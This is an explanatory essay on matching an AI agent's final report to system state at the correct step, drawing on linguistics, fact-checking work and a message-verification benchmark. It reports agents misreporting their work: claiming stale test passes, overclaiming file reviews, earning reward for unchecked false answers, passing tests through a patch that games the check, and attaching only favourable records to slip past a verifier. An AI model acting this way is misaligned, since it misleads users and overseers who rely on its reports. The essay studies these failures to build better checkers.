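# Matching an AI agent's claims to the state of the system at the right point in its run

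## How an agent's claim can be true at one step and false at another

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can take actions as well as write. At each step, the model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file, running a command or querying a database. The program carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to select its next action. A coding agent may take dozens of these steps before it stops and writes a final report of what it did and what resulted. This report may be the only part of the run that the user reads.

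A run's trajectory is the ordered record of its actions, what each one returned, and the states the system passed through. The state at step t is the files, databases and services as they stand just after action t, and the final state is the one after the last action. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for scoring agent runs, writes a trajectory as alternating states and actions (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …), but for language-model agents it uses "state" to mean the text of the interaction so far. The difference matters for checking claims because a file can change without that text recording the change. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome. An agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

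A user could check an agent's report by redoing the work, but then delegating it would save no work. Developers therefore use a matcher, a program or second model that selects evidence to check a claim against and returns a verdict. They use matchers to choose among several attempts at one task, to audit finished work, and to train the agent by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and an update makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely, including any that scored well because of false reports.

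In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a small case of this, in which a model had to judge whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" earned a reward b without any check, while "buggy" earned r only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed. If the model finds such an input for a buggy function with probability p, answering "buggy" earns pr on average, while falsely answering "correct" always earns b. To a first approximation, training favors the false answer whenever b is larger than pr. On a logic task where a checker could certify either answer, rewarding only certified answers kept the model 90–99.5% honest. The checker also has to examine what actually ran. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes how a logged summary can diverge from the run, so that a reward computed from the summary credits work the agent never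 did.

### A run of twenty steps

In this invented run, a user asks a coding agent to fix a small program. The steps missing from the table only read files.

| Step | Action | What came back | State just after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Creates debug.log | File written | debug.log exists |
| 5 | Runs 48 tests | 2 fail | Unchanged |
| 8 | Edits parser.py | Edit saved | New version of the parser |
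| 12 | Runs the build and the tests | Everything passes | The build works |
| 15 | Renames a setting in config.py | Edit saved | The build is broken |
| 17 | Deletes debug.log | File removed | No debug.log; build still broken |
| 18 | Runs a linter | Finds nothing | Unchanged |
| 20 | Writes the report | – | Unchanged |

The agent does not notice the break at step 15 because it never builds the program again. The clean linter result at step 18 does not rule out a broken build, because a linter scans source code for suspicious patterns and can pass a program that does not build.

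### Event claims and state claims

"I created debug.log" and "Two tests failed on the first run" are event claims. They describe things that happened during the run, so nothing that happens later can make them false. The agent created debug.log at step 4, and deleting the file at step 17 doesn't change that.

"The build passes" is a state claim, which describes the system at a particular time and can be made false by later events. It is true at step 12 and false from step 15 onward. A state claim holds at step t if an earlier event brought the condition about and no event in between ended it. A matcher can settle an event claim by finding the event in the record, but to settle a state claim it needs the step the claim refers to and the events leading up to it.

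"The build succeeded" is harder to match to a moment in the run. Literally, it is an event claim that becomes true at step 12 and remains true afterward. But a user who reads it in a closing report will probably take it to describe the program they have just received, which does not build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* describes tense as the grammatical marking of when an event occurs or a state holds. Tense therefore narrows the choice of moment but does not always settle it.

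*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a working checker that makes a similar division. The checker ties each claim about what happened to one recorded tool call using a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the call's content. Requirements on the delivered result need "world" evidence, which comes from inspecting or running the delivered files. Evidence from the record alone can neither satisfy nor refute such a requirement, so the checker could not accept "the build passes" based only on the passing build recorded at step 12.

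### Why a matcher needs a third verdict

A matcher returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undetermined. It needs the third because a lack of evidence for a claim is different from evidence against it. In *AgentEval*, which describes a system for assessing agents that act on databases and documents, Ruiqi Gao (2026) writes, "Evidence loss cannot change past behavior". If someone lost the output of step 12, "the build succeeded" would be just as true as before, but a matcher could no longer confirm it.

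Adding "undetermined" as a third verdict can change results considerably. In one of Gao's experiments, the agent needed an answer from the requester to know which document to write, and Gao withheld it. A check of the goal alone marked all six completed runs as failures. The three-valued assessment found a violation in one run and left the other five undetermined, because the right document couldn't be known without the answer. With undetermined verdicts, the success rate becomes a range. If n₊ of N claims are supported and n₀ are undetermined, the share of true claims lies anywhere from n₊/N to (n₊ + n₀)/N, provided that the definite verdicts are correct and each undetermined claim is either true or false.

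### Four ways to match a claim to a state

Final-state matching compares every claim with the final state only. A good argument for this is that an agent can fill its trajectory with reassuring text more easily than it can fake a database. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checkers for agent tasks, requires them to judge a requirement by the state wherever the state can show whether it holds, and no evidence from the dialogue may overturn that result. In one test, the researchers took a customer-service run and removed the call that logged the customer's identity check. The customer's date of birth was still in the conversation, and a checker generated without the rule passed the run because of it. But some requirements, such as searching the knowledge base, leave no mark on the state, and for those *Veritas* checks the record of the process, which a matcher confined to the final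 state cannot do.

Any-step matching accepts a claim if the record supports it at some step, whatever happened later. This can lead to mistakes even within a single test. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Xueping Gao, 2026) describes an example from a repair to the web framework Django. The task was to make an explicit flush command push buffered output through to the underlying stream. The test wrote some text, flushed, wrote again, and then checked whether the underlying stream had received a flush at any point. One model's patch triggered a flush on every write but left the explicit command useless. It passed because the test counted the flushes triggered by writes. When Gao cleared the earlier observations after a write and only then issued the command, the patch failed.

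Dated matching compares a claim with the step or interval that its wording refers to. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents from NashNova Research, applies this method to facts about companies and markets. Each claim keeps its stated period, and the auditor may refute it only with evidence for that period, so this year's revenue cannot refute a statement about last year's. Words like "latest" refer to the time when the agent generated its answer, even if the user asked earlier. When an agent reports on its own run, the periods are steps, and the matcher has to work them out from the sentence.

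Under still-valid matching, evidence from an earlier step supports a claim about the final state if and only if nothing the claim depends on changed after that step, up to and including the last action. The claim "the build passes" depends partly on config.py, which changed at step 15, so the result of step 12 is stale evidence, meaning a true record of an earlier check whose result no longer holds, or is no longer known to hold. The claim "parser.py contains the new code" depends only on parser.py, which hasn't changed since the edit at step 8, so that edit still supports the claim at step 20.

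The hard part is choosing D. If it is too small, stale results are accepted, and if it is too large, editing a comment invalidates every earlier test run. Xueping Gao takes a cautious approach, counting an agent's completion as supported only if, among other things, the latest passing result for each of two named checks carries the digest of the final source code. A result from step 12 would not count, because it would carry the digest of the code from before the setting was renamed.

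The next table shows the results of applying the four methods to three claims from the run. It assumes that the build can be run on the delivered files for final-state and dated matching, but that only the record is available for still-valid matching.

| Claim in the report | Final-state | Any-step | Dated | Still-valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The build succeeded" | Contradicted | Supported | Supported (step 12) | Supported, as an event |
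| "The build passes" | Contradicted | Supported | Contradicted | Undetermined |
| "I created debug.log" | Contradicted | Supported | Supported (step 4) | Supported, as an event |

Final-state matching rejects two true event claims. It rejects the claim that the agent created debug.log because the file is missing from the final state. A more careful matcher would return "undetermined", since the file may have existed earlier. If final-state matching were used as a reward, it would penalize the agent for a true statement. Any-step matching accepts every claim, including the one that is false of the delivered program.

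Dated and still-valid matching give different results only for the claim "the build passes". Dated matching determines when to check the claim, which for a present-tense claim is the final state. Still-valid matching determines whether an earlier result can replace a new check at that point. A sensible matcher would probably use both and rerun the build wherever it could. Rerunning the build here would change the verdict from "undetermined" to "contradicted".

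### Truth, evidence and the reader

A claim may be false, the agent may have had no good evidence for it, or it may mislead the person who reads it, and these three failures are easy to confuse. "The build passes" fails in all three ways, since the only evidence for it was stale. If the change at step 15 had been harmless, the same sentence would be true, but the agent would still have had no current evidence for it, because it never ran the build on the edited code. "The build succeeded" is true, and step 12 is evidence for it, but it would still mislead a user who goes on to install the program. The agent would avoid misleading that user by saying, "The build succeeded before I renamed a setting in config.py, and I have not rebuilt since."

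The auditors in *AgenticFinBench* checked separately whether the agent's own trajectory supported each claim and whether the claim was true. Outside sources confirmed between 43% and 91% of the claims that the trajectory didn't support, so flagging all of these as hallucinations would have produced many false alarms. An agent can also have evidence for a false claim, for example when it accurately repeats a tool's wrong output.

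*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents mislead readers about their work, using OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks given to twelve models. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of those runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not mention the unread files (27.5%). The benchmark measures whether the agent read the files at all. It does not measure timing, so it would miss an agent that ran a check and then made a change that invalidated the result.

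### What can change after a check

In the invented run, the agent undoes its own result, and real agents do something similar. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on the scikit-learn library in which the agent regained access to current evidence about its task, then edited the code without consulting that evidence again. The original tests passed, but nothing in the run showed that the agent had looked at current evidence after its last edits.

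Other people and other agents can change the state too. Huang and colleagues save a coding agent's run partway through and continue it twice, once undisturbed and once with a change such as an edit by a user or collaborator, a restarted process or a revised goal. All 17 systems did worse after a change. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, fell from 67% success to 25%. In the ten scenarios built around stale evidence, no system succeeded in both versions of a run. This result doesn't measure how often agents made false reports, because success required passing every applicable check, including one for a fresh observation. An agent that left correct code without checking the state again would also have failed.

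Changes the agent didn't make can also turn a true claim false. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta Superintelligence Labs, places agents in simulated environments that keep changing whether or not the agent acts. Such changes make still-valid matching harder. A matcher can find the agent's own edit to config.py in the trajectory. If a colleague had made the same edit, a search of the agent's actions would find nothing, and the matcher would wrongly accept the result of step 12. Comparing file digests would catch the colleague's edit, but only a new build could catch a change on a remote server that the build relies on.

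## One report read sentence by sentence: tense, aspect and sequence words

At step 20 of the invented run, suppose the agent hands over this report:

1. At first, before I changed the parser, two of the 48 tests failed.
2. I have edited parser.py.
3. The build succeeded.
4. I kept debug.log until the tests passed, then deleted it.
5. I was renaming the settings in config.py.
6. After the build, I ran a linter.
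7. It now finds no problems.
8. The build still works.
9. I never edited the tests.
10. Build: passing

This report includes "The build succeeded", "The build still works" and "Build: passing" because they sound alike but need different evidence. A real agent would be unlikely to describe the build three times.

### Which past moment a past tense refers to

The simplest definition of the past tense is "at some earlier time". In the notation of LibreTexts' *Tense relates Topic Time to the Time of Utterance*, past(p) is true at the time of utterance TU if and only if ∃t[t < TU ∧ p is true at t]. Any-step matching follows this definition. It looks for one step at which the build succeeded and stops when it finds step 12.

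In 1973 the linguist Barbara Partee gave an example that the "some earlier time" definition doesn't fit. As LibreTexts retells it, a couple have just set off by car when the wife says, "I didn't turn off the stove." She is talking about the time shortly before they left. Under the definition, her sentence could mean that she has never turned off the stove, which is surely false, or that there was some past time when she didn't turn it off, which is true of everybody and no reason to drive back. Some linguists keep the definition and let the context limit which times count, but a matcher has to find those limits either way.

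"The tests didn't fail" would cause the same trouble in an agent's report. Step 5 makes it false on the "no past time" reading. Any step at which no test failed, even one that only read files, makes it true on the "some past time" reading. The user needs to know which test run the agent meant.

Reichenbach offers a way to narrow this down in *The Tenses of Verbs*, part of a 1947 logic textbook. He separates the time of speech (S), the time of the event (E) and the reference time (R) from which the speaker views the event. In the table, a dash means "earlier than" and a comma means "at the same time as".

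| Tense | Example | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Past perfect | "The build had succeeded" | E – R – S |
| Simple past | "The build succeeded" | E, R – S |
| Present perfect | "The build has succeeded" | E – R, S |
| Present | "The build works" | E, R, S |

In the invented run, S is step 20. The first three rows describe the same event, at step 12, and differ only in the reference time, R. The reference time matters because, on Reichenbach's account, words like "now" and "yesterday" attach to R, not E. His example is "Now that John tells me this I have mailed the letter", where "now" is the moment of speaking and the mailing came earlier.

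In *The present perfect puzzle*, the linguist Wolfgang Klein objects that Reichenbach describes the reference time only as the time of some other event, when many sentences have no other event. Klein replaces it with "topic time", the time about which the speaker is making a claim. In his example, a lawyer asks a witness, "What did you notice when you checked the cellar?" and the witness answers, "The door was open." The door may have been open for weeks and may still be open, but the witness makes a claim only about the moment of the check, because the lawyer asked about that moment. For Klein, tense relates the topic time to the time of speaking, and aspect relates it to the time of the situation. The topic time can fall inside the situation ("was opening"), include its end ("opened") or come after it ("has opened").

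The question put to the witness fixes the topic time, the time the answer is about, but a closing report usually has no such question. "The build succeeded" is a good answer about step 12 if the user wants to know what the agent did. But a user who wants to know what they have just received needs a claim about the present, so the past tense is the wrong form.

### Results that need not last

The present perfect in "I have edited parser.py" has a topic time that includes the moment of speaking, but this does not justify checking every present perfect claim against the final state. Klein (2014) argues in *Is aspect time-relational?* that neither "Ira opened the window" nor "Ira has opened the window" settles whether the window is open now. The verb "open" covers two phases, not open and then open, so the window must have been open just after the event, but someone may have closed it five minutes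 later.

By the same reasoning, "I have edited parser.py" requires that the agent edited the file at some step and that the change was in place just afterward. Undoing the edit at step 16 would not have made the sentence false. Nothing undid the edit here, so the sentence is true and the user will find what they expect. "The build has succeeded" would also be true, but probably more misleading than "The build succeeded", because it leads the user to think about the present.

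Many grammarians have described the perfect's link to the present as "current relevance", but Klein doubts that the notion can work as a test. "He won a million in the lottery" can explain why John is so cheerful these days, and though it is in the simple past, it is as relevant to the present as any sentence in the perfect. A matcher therefore can't tell whether a result still holds by looking for the word "has".

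### Unfinished actions

In "I was renaming the settings in config.py", the topic time lies inside the action, so the sentence can be true even if the action never finished. The agent renamed only one setting, at step 15, so the progressive might be true even though "I renamed the settings" would be false.

Whether a progressive implies the finished action depends on the verb. David Dowty (1986), in *The Effects of Aspectual Class on the Temporal Structure of Discourse*, sorts sentences by what they imply about the parts of an interval:

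- A state, such as being asleep from one until two, holds at every part of the interval.
- An activity, such as walking, holds at every part down to a certain size.
- For an accomplishment, such as building a house between September and June, the sentence is false of every shorter part.

Linguists use the term "imperfective paradox" for the fact that someone who was walking has walked, but someone who was building a house may never have built one.

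Renaming a group of settings is an accomplishment, which makes the agent's sentence hard to check. Dowty's simple rule for the progressive requires the whole action to take place over some longer interval, so it makes the sentence false. He notes that a better rule would consider how events might have continued from that point. The sentence would then be true if the agent was on its way to renaming the rest. One recorded edit can't establish that, so the fair verdict is "undetermined".

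Language models handle this distinction poorly in the tests that exist. Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, gave seven open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters 400 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second was true, false or unknown given the first. For example, "The carpenter was building a gazebo" doesn't establish whether the carpenter built one. On the 100 pairs of this kind, the models answered "true" in 53–100% of cases, and six of the seven did so at least 94% of the time. When the text added that a storm had destroyed the frame before the roof was on, they still answered "true" in 46–75% of cases. The prompt had told them to reason like a strict logician and use only the text.

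Explaining the grammar in the prompt cut Qwen2.5's false completions from 53% to 9%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on the easy cases, such as "was running" implying "ran", from 97% to 72%. The explanation did not improve the results of DeepSeek's model.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, compared seven models with human readers on 16 short stories, using 30 versions of each prompt. After "Lena ran down the stairs", models and people did equally well at judging that Lena was downstairs (88% each). After "Lena was running down the stairs", the expected answer is that "Lena not downstairs" is true. People gave it 71% of the time and the models 18%. When the researchers put the question positively, the expected answer was "false", and the figures were 61% and 35%.

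Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the error may be out of date. No one appears to have published a test of whether a model can match the tense or sequence words in an agent's report to the right step. A matcher that shared the bias would treat "I was renaming the settings" as "I renamed the settings". If it were also lenient, it might then find the single rename at step 15 and accept a claim of finished work that the agent didn't quite make.

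### The order of sentences and the words that change it

Readers also infer when events happened from the order of the sentences. In Dowty's example "John entered the president's office. The president walked over to him", the president walks over after John enters. In "John entered the president's office. The president sat behind a huge desk", the president is sitting as John enters and probably was before.

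Dowty derives both effects from one rule. In a narrative, each sentence's reference time falls just after the previous sentence's, unless a time expression such as "at 2 PM" sets a different one. An accomplishment is true of exactly one interval, so two in a row can't overlap. A state can be true of a longer interval than the one under discussion, and readers usually infer from general knowledge that it began earlier.

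Because of this, a report can be false even when each sentence in it is true. Suppose the agent had written, "I renamed a setting in config.py. The build succeeded." Both things happened, but a reader will think the build came after the rename, when it came before, at step 12. A matcher that checks one sentence at a time would pass both. The rule applies only to narratives. If the agent lists its changes file by file, the order of the lines may not match the order of the work, and a matcher that treated the list as a sequence would report errors that aren't there.

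Sequence words make the order explicit, though each leaves something open.

"At first, before I changed the parser, two of the 48 tests failed" is the easiest sentence in the report to check. For it to be true, a test run with two failures (step 5) must come before the edit to the parser (step 8). "At first" also implies that the failures did not last, so readers won't think two tests are still failing in the same way.

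"After the build, I ran a linter" is true because the build was step 12 and the linter was step 18. An edit between those steps broke the build, but "after" gives only their order, not how close together they were. A matcher should therefore not require that the linter ran on the code that had just built, though a reader may well picture that.

"I kept debug.log until the tests passed, then deleted it" contains two claims. The file must exist in every state from its creation at step 4 to the passing tests at step 12, and the deletion must come later, as it does at step 17. "Until" doesn't strictly mean that the agent deleted the file as soon as the tests passed, although readers tend to infer this. Someone can say "I kept it until the tests passed, and for a while after that" without contradicting themselves. The "until" of temporal logic, a formal language for claims about order, doesn't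 require an immediate end either.

"It now finds no problems" describes the final state. The evidence is the linter run at step 18, which is still valid because nothing changed afterward. "Now" also suggests that the linter found problems earlier, but the agent ran it only once, so the record has no earlier result to confirm this.

In "The build still works", the agent assumes that the build worked earlier and claims that it works at step 20. The assumption is true at step 12, but the claim is false on any reasonable reading of "still". An any-step matcher would accept the sentence because of the assumption alone.

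"I never edited the tests" is a claim about the whole run. Dowty shows that negating a simple sentence turns it into a state, which holds at every part of its interval, so a matcher has to inspect every step from 1 to 20. It also needs a complete record. A missing log entry affects most event claims only if it recorded the event. But if any entry is missing when the claim is "never", that entry could have recorded a counterexample, so the verdict should be "undetermined".

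### A label with no tense

"Build: passing" has no finite verb, meaning a verb that carries tense, such as "is" or "was". On Klein's account, the finite verb ties a claim to a topic time, so the grammar of this line doesn't fix one. Reichenbach observes that participles and adjectives describe things that extend over a stretch of time, so "passing" suggests an ongoing condition rather than a single event, but it doesn't establish when that condition ends.

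Layout usually shows what time the line describes. Under a heading like "Results at step 12", it describes step 12. In a table of checks with the time of each run, it describes the time in its row. On its own at the end of a report, it could describe either the current condition of the program or the result of the last build. The second reading is plausible because the small "build passing" labels that many software projects display online show the result of the latest recorded build. In the invented run, the latest recorded build passed but the delivered program does not build, so the line is false on the first reading and true on the second.

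### Judging the words or judging what a reader will infer

"The build succeeded" is literally true, and one argument for a matcher to accept it on that basis is fairness, since an agent that described step 12 correctly has made no false statement. Another is consistency. Two people who check the sentence against the record will agree that a build succeeded at step 12, but they may well disagree about what a typical reader would conclude from it. If a matcher has to judge that too, it can penalize the agent for things the sentence didn't imply. In the comparison by de Langis and colleagues, human readers gave the expected answer to even simple questions about finished and unfinished actions only 61–71% of the time when the verb was progressive.

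Klein sides with the literal reading as an account of what the words mean. One of his examples is *God Was Here, but He Left Early*, the name of a short story by Irwin Shaw. Readers will take it to mean that God is still away, but Klein points out that the words would remain true if God had since come back.

The opposing argument starts from how people use reports. A user who reads "the build succeeded" may install the program. If the program is broken, it fails for that user whether the report was false or the user wrongly inferred from it that the program still builds. That inference is also reasonable. Dowty describes a principle of "inertia" in how people understand a text. If a story mentions that a book is on the table, the reader assumes it stays there until the narrator reports a change. "Mary removed the book from the table" is then a natural continuation, and "Mary put the book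 on the table" is a strange one. Similarly, someone who reads in a closing report that the build succeeded, and reads of no later change, will assume that the program still builds.

Dowty adds that the assumption is stronger for some states than for others. Nobody expects a runner who is at the finish line to stay there. A working build can easily break while a project is under active repair, and a programmer who had watched the agent edit config.py after step 12 would not assume the build still worked. A user who reads only the report doesn't know about the edit. The agent has the edit in its record and could have mentioned it in half a sentence.

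A matcher can avoid much of the disagreement by returning one verdict on a sentence's literal meaning and another on the inference that the result still holds when the user reads the report. Adding a denial to the sentence shows whether the lasting result is inferred or claimed. "The build succeeded, but it no longer works" makes sense, so the lasting result is only an inference. "The build still works, but it no longer works" is a contradiction, so the lasting result is part of the claim.

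### How fact-checkers align claims with evidence

Researchers who build automatic fact-checkers met the problem of dates some years ago. Allein, Augenstein and Moens (2020), in *Time-Aware Evidence Ranking for Fact-Checking*, tried four rules for ranking web pages as evidence:

- newest first
- newest first, leaving out anything published after the claim
- closest in date to the claim
- closest in date to the other evidence

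The researchers trained three models on 34,924 claims from 26 fact-checking websites. No rule was best everywhere. Newest-first improved two of the models by about 3 points of Micro F1, an accuracy score, and made the third slightly worse. Choosing the best rule for each website separately improved the models by 7.44, 8.46 and 3.63 points. Final-state matching resembles newest-first, so these results give some reason to doubt that any such rule suits every claim.

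All four rules rely on publication dates, which don't help with an agent's report because every sentence in it dates from step 20. Allein, Saelens and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Temporal Reasoning for Evidence-Based Fact-Checking*, also used the time expressions inside the text and placed claims and evidence on a shared timeline. Their models beat versions without this information by up to 9% in Micro F1. In a small manual check, though, the tool that extracted time expressions found only 56% of them.

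*Evidence-Based Temporal Fact Verification* (Barik, Hsu and Lee, 2024) describes the closest design to dated matching. The system splits a claim into events, each with its own date, and looks for evidence for each event. It rejects the claim if the evidence refutes any event, accepts it if the evidence supports all of them, and otherwise answers "not enough info". On two sets of claims whose dates the researchers had partly altered, it labeled 52.15% and 54.01% correctly, compared with 44.38% and 31.66% for the best competing system. These scores are modest, since always giving the most common answer would have scored about 42% and 49%. Without the split into events, its scores fell to 46.92% and 39.64%. That drop is the best evidence here for splitting a claim like "I kept debug.log until the tests passed, then deleted it" into events before checking it.

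One claim in their data, that the model Ashley Graham appeared on a magazine cover in 2018, was wrongly labeled "refuted" on the evidence of a 2017 cover. A cover in 2017 doesn't rule out another in 2018. Final-state matching makes a similar mistake with the deleted debug.log.

### From wording to verdict

None of these systems had to interpret "still" or a bare past tense. For an agent's report, a matcher could proceed as follows:

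1. Split the sentence into single claims, and decide whether each describes an event or a state. Progressives and negated sentences count as states.
2. Find the time. Use explicit time and sequence words first, then tense, then the surrounding sentences if the report is a narrative. For a label without a verb, use the layout.
3. Turn that time into steps. An event needs one matching step in the interval, a state has to hold throughout it, and "never" needs a complete record of the run.
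4. Check the literal reading against those steps.
5. If the claim describes an event with a lasting result, check whether the result holds in the final state. Skip this when the wording rules it out, as "at first" does.
6. If the two readings agree, return their verdict. If they differ, return "undetermined" and attach both.

The table applies the procedure to the report, assuming a complete record and a matcher that can rebuild the delivered program.

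| Sentence | Steps to inspect | Literal reading | Inferred reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "At first… two… failed" | 5, 8 | Supported | None | Supported |
| 2. "I have edited parser.py" | 8, final state | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| 3. "The build succeeded" | 12, final state | Supported | Contradicted | Undetermined |
| 4. "I kept debug.log until…" | 4–12, 17, final state | Supported | Supported | Supported |
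| 5. "I was renaming the settings" | 15, final state | Undetermined | Contradicted | Undetermined |
| 6. "After the build, I ran a linter" | 12, 18 | Supported | None | Supported |
| 7. "It now finds no problems" | 18, final state | Supported | None | Supported |
| 8. "The build still works" | 12, final state | Contradicted | None | Contradicted |
| 9. "I never edited the tests" | 1–20 | Supported | None | Supported |
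| 10. "Build: passing" | 12, final state | Supported (last recorded build) | Contradicted (delivered program) | Undetermined |

Dated matching alone supported "the build succeeded". This procedure is stricter, but only where the difference between the two readings could hurt someone. If the rename at step 15 had been harmless, both readings would have been true and the sentence would have passed.

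"Undetermined" also means something different for "the build succeeded" than it does when a log is lost. Recovering a lost log can settle whether something happened. Here the matcher already has evidence that the build passed at step 12 and fails at step 20, and more evidence will not show which step the agent meant.

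## A test suite that passed and later failed: the Proof-Carrying Messages benchmark

The procedure above assumes the matcher can read the whole record and rebuild the delivered program. When one agent hands work to another, the receiver often can do neither. It gets a message such as "the tests passed" and has to decide whether to act on it, perhaps by merging the code. A signature on the message doesn't show that the claim is true, because a sender can sign a false claim.

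*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol for this situation. Each claim in a message carries records from a log that the sending agent cannot write to. A separate service, the signer, keeps the log and holds the signing keys. The log is a Merkle tree, a structure in which a short chain of hashes proves that a record is in the log without revealing the other records. The receiver can check a whole message offline in about a millisecond.

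PCM has four types of claim: that a test command passed, that a person approved a call, that the agent reached a network host, and that the agent wrote a file with certain contents. It has no type for "the build succeeded", so this section uses the tests from step 12 of the invented run instead. It assumes that these tests run on the built program, so they would fail if anyone ran them after step 15.

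### How a receiver checks "tests passed"

PCM counts a record as proof only if a source other than the agent supplied its contents. The signer logs a command's outcome as independent if a separate executor ran the command, and as the agent's own report if the agent ran it in its own process and reported the outcome. An agent can therefore get an invented passing test run into the log, but only as its own report.

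The log also hides each command by storing a commitment instead, which is a code computed from the command and a secret random number. To show a command to the receiver, the sender reveals the command and the number, and the receiver recomputes the code. The sender reveals the command its claim depends on and keeps the others private, which is called selective disclosure. The sender also chooses which records to attach.

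Suppose an executor ran `pytest` at step 12, and at step 20 the coding agent claims to a second agent that `pytest` passed. It attaches the record of the call and the record of the result. The receiver then does the following:

1. It checks the signer's signature on the message, and rejects the whole message if the signature is wrong.
2. It checks that the claim names a single plain test command, starting with one of 42 listed test programs. A claim about `pytest || true` fails here, because that command reports success whatever the tests do.
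3. It looks for attached records. If there are none, the claim is unproven.
4. It checks that each record is intact, is in the log and comes from the sender's own run. If any record is not, the claim has failed.
5. It looks for a call whose revealed command is exactly the one in the claim. If no attached record could be that call, the claim has failed.
6. It reads the result of the call. An independent success makes the claim proven, a success that only the agent reported leaves it unproven, and a recorded failure makes it failed.

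The receiver accepts a message if everything it requires is proven, and rejects it if any claim has failed. It treats a claim that has been neither proven nor failed as the sender's unverified assertion.

"Proven" and "unproven" correspond roughly to "supported" and "undetermined", but "failed" is broader than "contradicted" because it also includes claims that the attached records don't support. In the benchmark, the receiver rejected two honest messages about reaching a host because the host had returned "404 not found" and the executor had logged that response as an error. A matcher using this report's three verdicts would have returned "undetermined" for both.

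### What the benchmark found

Ghosh built 926 messages from real runs, in which test suites ran, files changed and requests reached a local server. Of the messages, 712 are false and fall into 16 classes, such as invented events, edited records, expired permissions and lookalike web addresses. Ghosh labeled each message based on what had happened in the run, not from a verifier's output.

The PCM receiver accepted 10 of the 712 false messages (1.4%), rejected 626 and marked 76 as the sender's word. It treated all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report as unproven, as intended. A receiver using plain A2A, an agent messaging protocol that does not check message content, accepted all 712 false messages. Ghosh modeled six deployed protocols from their specifications, without running the protocols' own software, and these models accepted between 504 and 712.

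All ten messages that PCM accepted relied on stale evidence. In five of them, a test suite passed, then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and the sender cited the first write.

The benchmark's class for stale proofs has 40 messages, ten for each type of claim, and PCM accepted ten of the 40 (25%). But the class mixes two kinds of message. In 30 of them, the sender combined an old checkpoint, which is the signer's signed summary of the log at a certain length, with records that the signer added later. The shorter log can't contain those records, so the proof fails, and PCM accepted none of these messages. The other ten cited a genuine record, with a correct proof, of something that was later undone. PCM and every other receiver in the comparison accepted all ten.

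The acceptance rate for stale evidence, in the sense used here, is therefore 100%. The overall rate is only 1.4% mostly because the benchmark contains so few such messages. If Ghosh had built 100 of them instead of ten, and the receiver had accepted them all, the overall rate would have been about 12%. Neither the 100% nor the 1.4% is an estimate of how often real agents cite stale results.

Ghosh set a target of accepting no false messages and reports that PCM missed it, even though the specification had already described this limit. Whether the ten messages are false is debatable. PCM treats "tests passed" as an event claim, and the five claims about tests are true in that sense. They count as false in the benchmark because its labels for test claims are based on the suite's latest run, which is more useful to a receiver about to merge the code.

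Ghosh's labels for claims about files depend on what the file contained when the agent sent the message, while those for claims about tests depend on the last time anyone ran the suite. In the invented run, that was step 12, when everything passed. The benchmark would therefore label the agent's claim true and count a receiver as correct for accepting it, even though the delivered program does not build.

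### Why one passing run is enough

The checking rule needs only one success. If the attached records include a passing run and a failing run of the same suite, the checker returns "proven" regardless of which run came later. This is any-step matching, and the checker would still return "proven" if an honest sender attached the later failure and revealed its command.

Changing the rule so that the latest run takes precedence would not be enough, because the sender decides what to attach. PCM gives the sender a reason to attach the passing run, since a claim without support stays unproven, but no reason to attach the failing one. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes the same gap in a system where the services that an agent calls sign receipts for its actions. If the log's operator returns only ten of twenty matching receipts, each of the ten passes every check, and the owner can't tell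 that the others are missing.

An outside record-keeper solves only part of this problem. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites a test of the logs that agent software keeps about itself. Chaining the entries with hashes exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. PCM's signer similarly protects against events being left out of the log, but not against the sender withholding events that are in it.

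Zhao also explains that these gaps matter more for supporting a claim about everything an agent did than for contradicting it. One well-documented exception can contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that nothing is missing. For the same reason, the record from step 12 can support "the tests passed" but not "the tests still pass".

Giving freshness its own grade would help. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay about hardware design, Wang (2026) asks whether a record came from an authorized source, whether it meets the requirement, and whether everything it depends on is still the same. PCM's "proven" covers only the first two. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory system for coding agents that grades the strength of evidence separately from its freshness. If any fact behind an answer is stale, the system withholds the answer, however strong the evidence was, and lists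 what has changed. If the system knew that the tests depend on config.py, the second agent would learn that it needs to rerun them, which is more useful than being told that the result is "proven".

### Attaching every later record

Ghosh proposes two repairs for a later version of PCM, and has not yet tested either. One would make the sender attach the records it cites and every later record, up to the latest one when the message is signed. Each record in the log already carries its position in the run and the hash of the record before it. The signer would add the latest record's position and hash to the message, and the agent couldn't choose those values. If the sender left a record out, the positions would skip a number and the hashes would no longer match.

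The receiver would read the later records as well as the cited ones:

- If the same suite ran again and did not succeed, the claim has failed.
- If a later shell command failed or has no result, and the sender has not revealed what it was, the claim is unproven until the sender reveals it.
- For a claim about a file, a later write with different contents makes the claim failed, and a later write to an undisclosed path makes it unproven.

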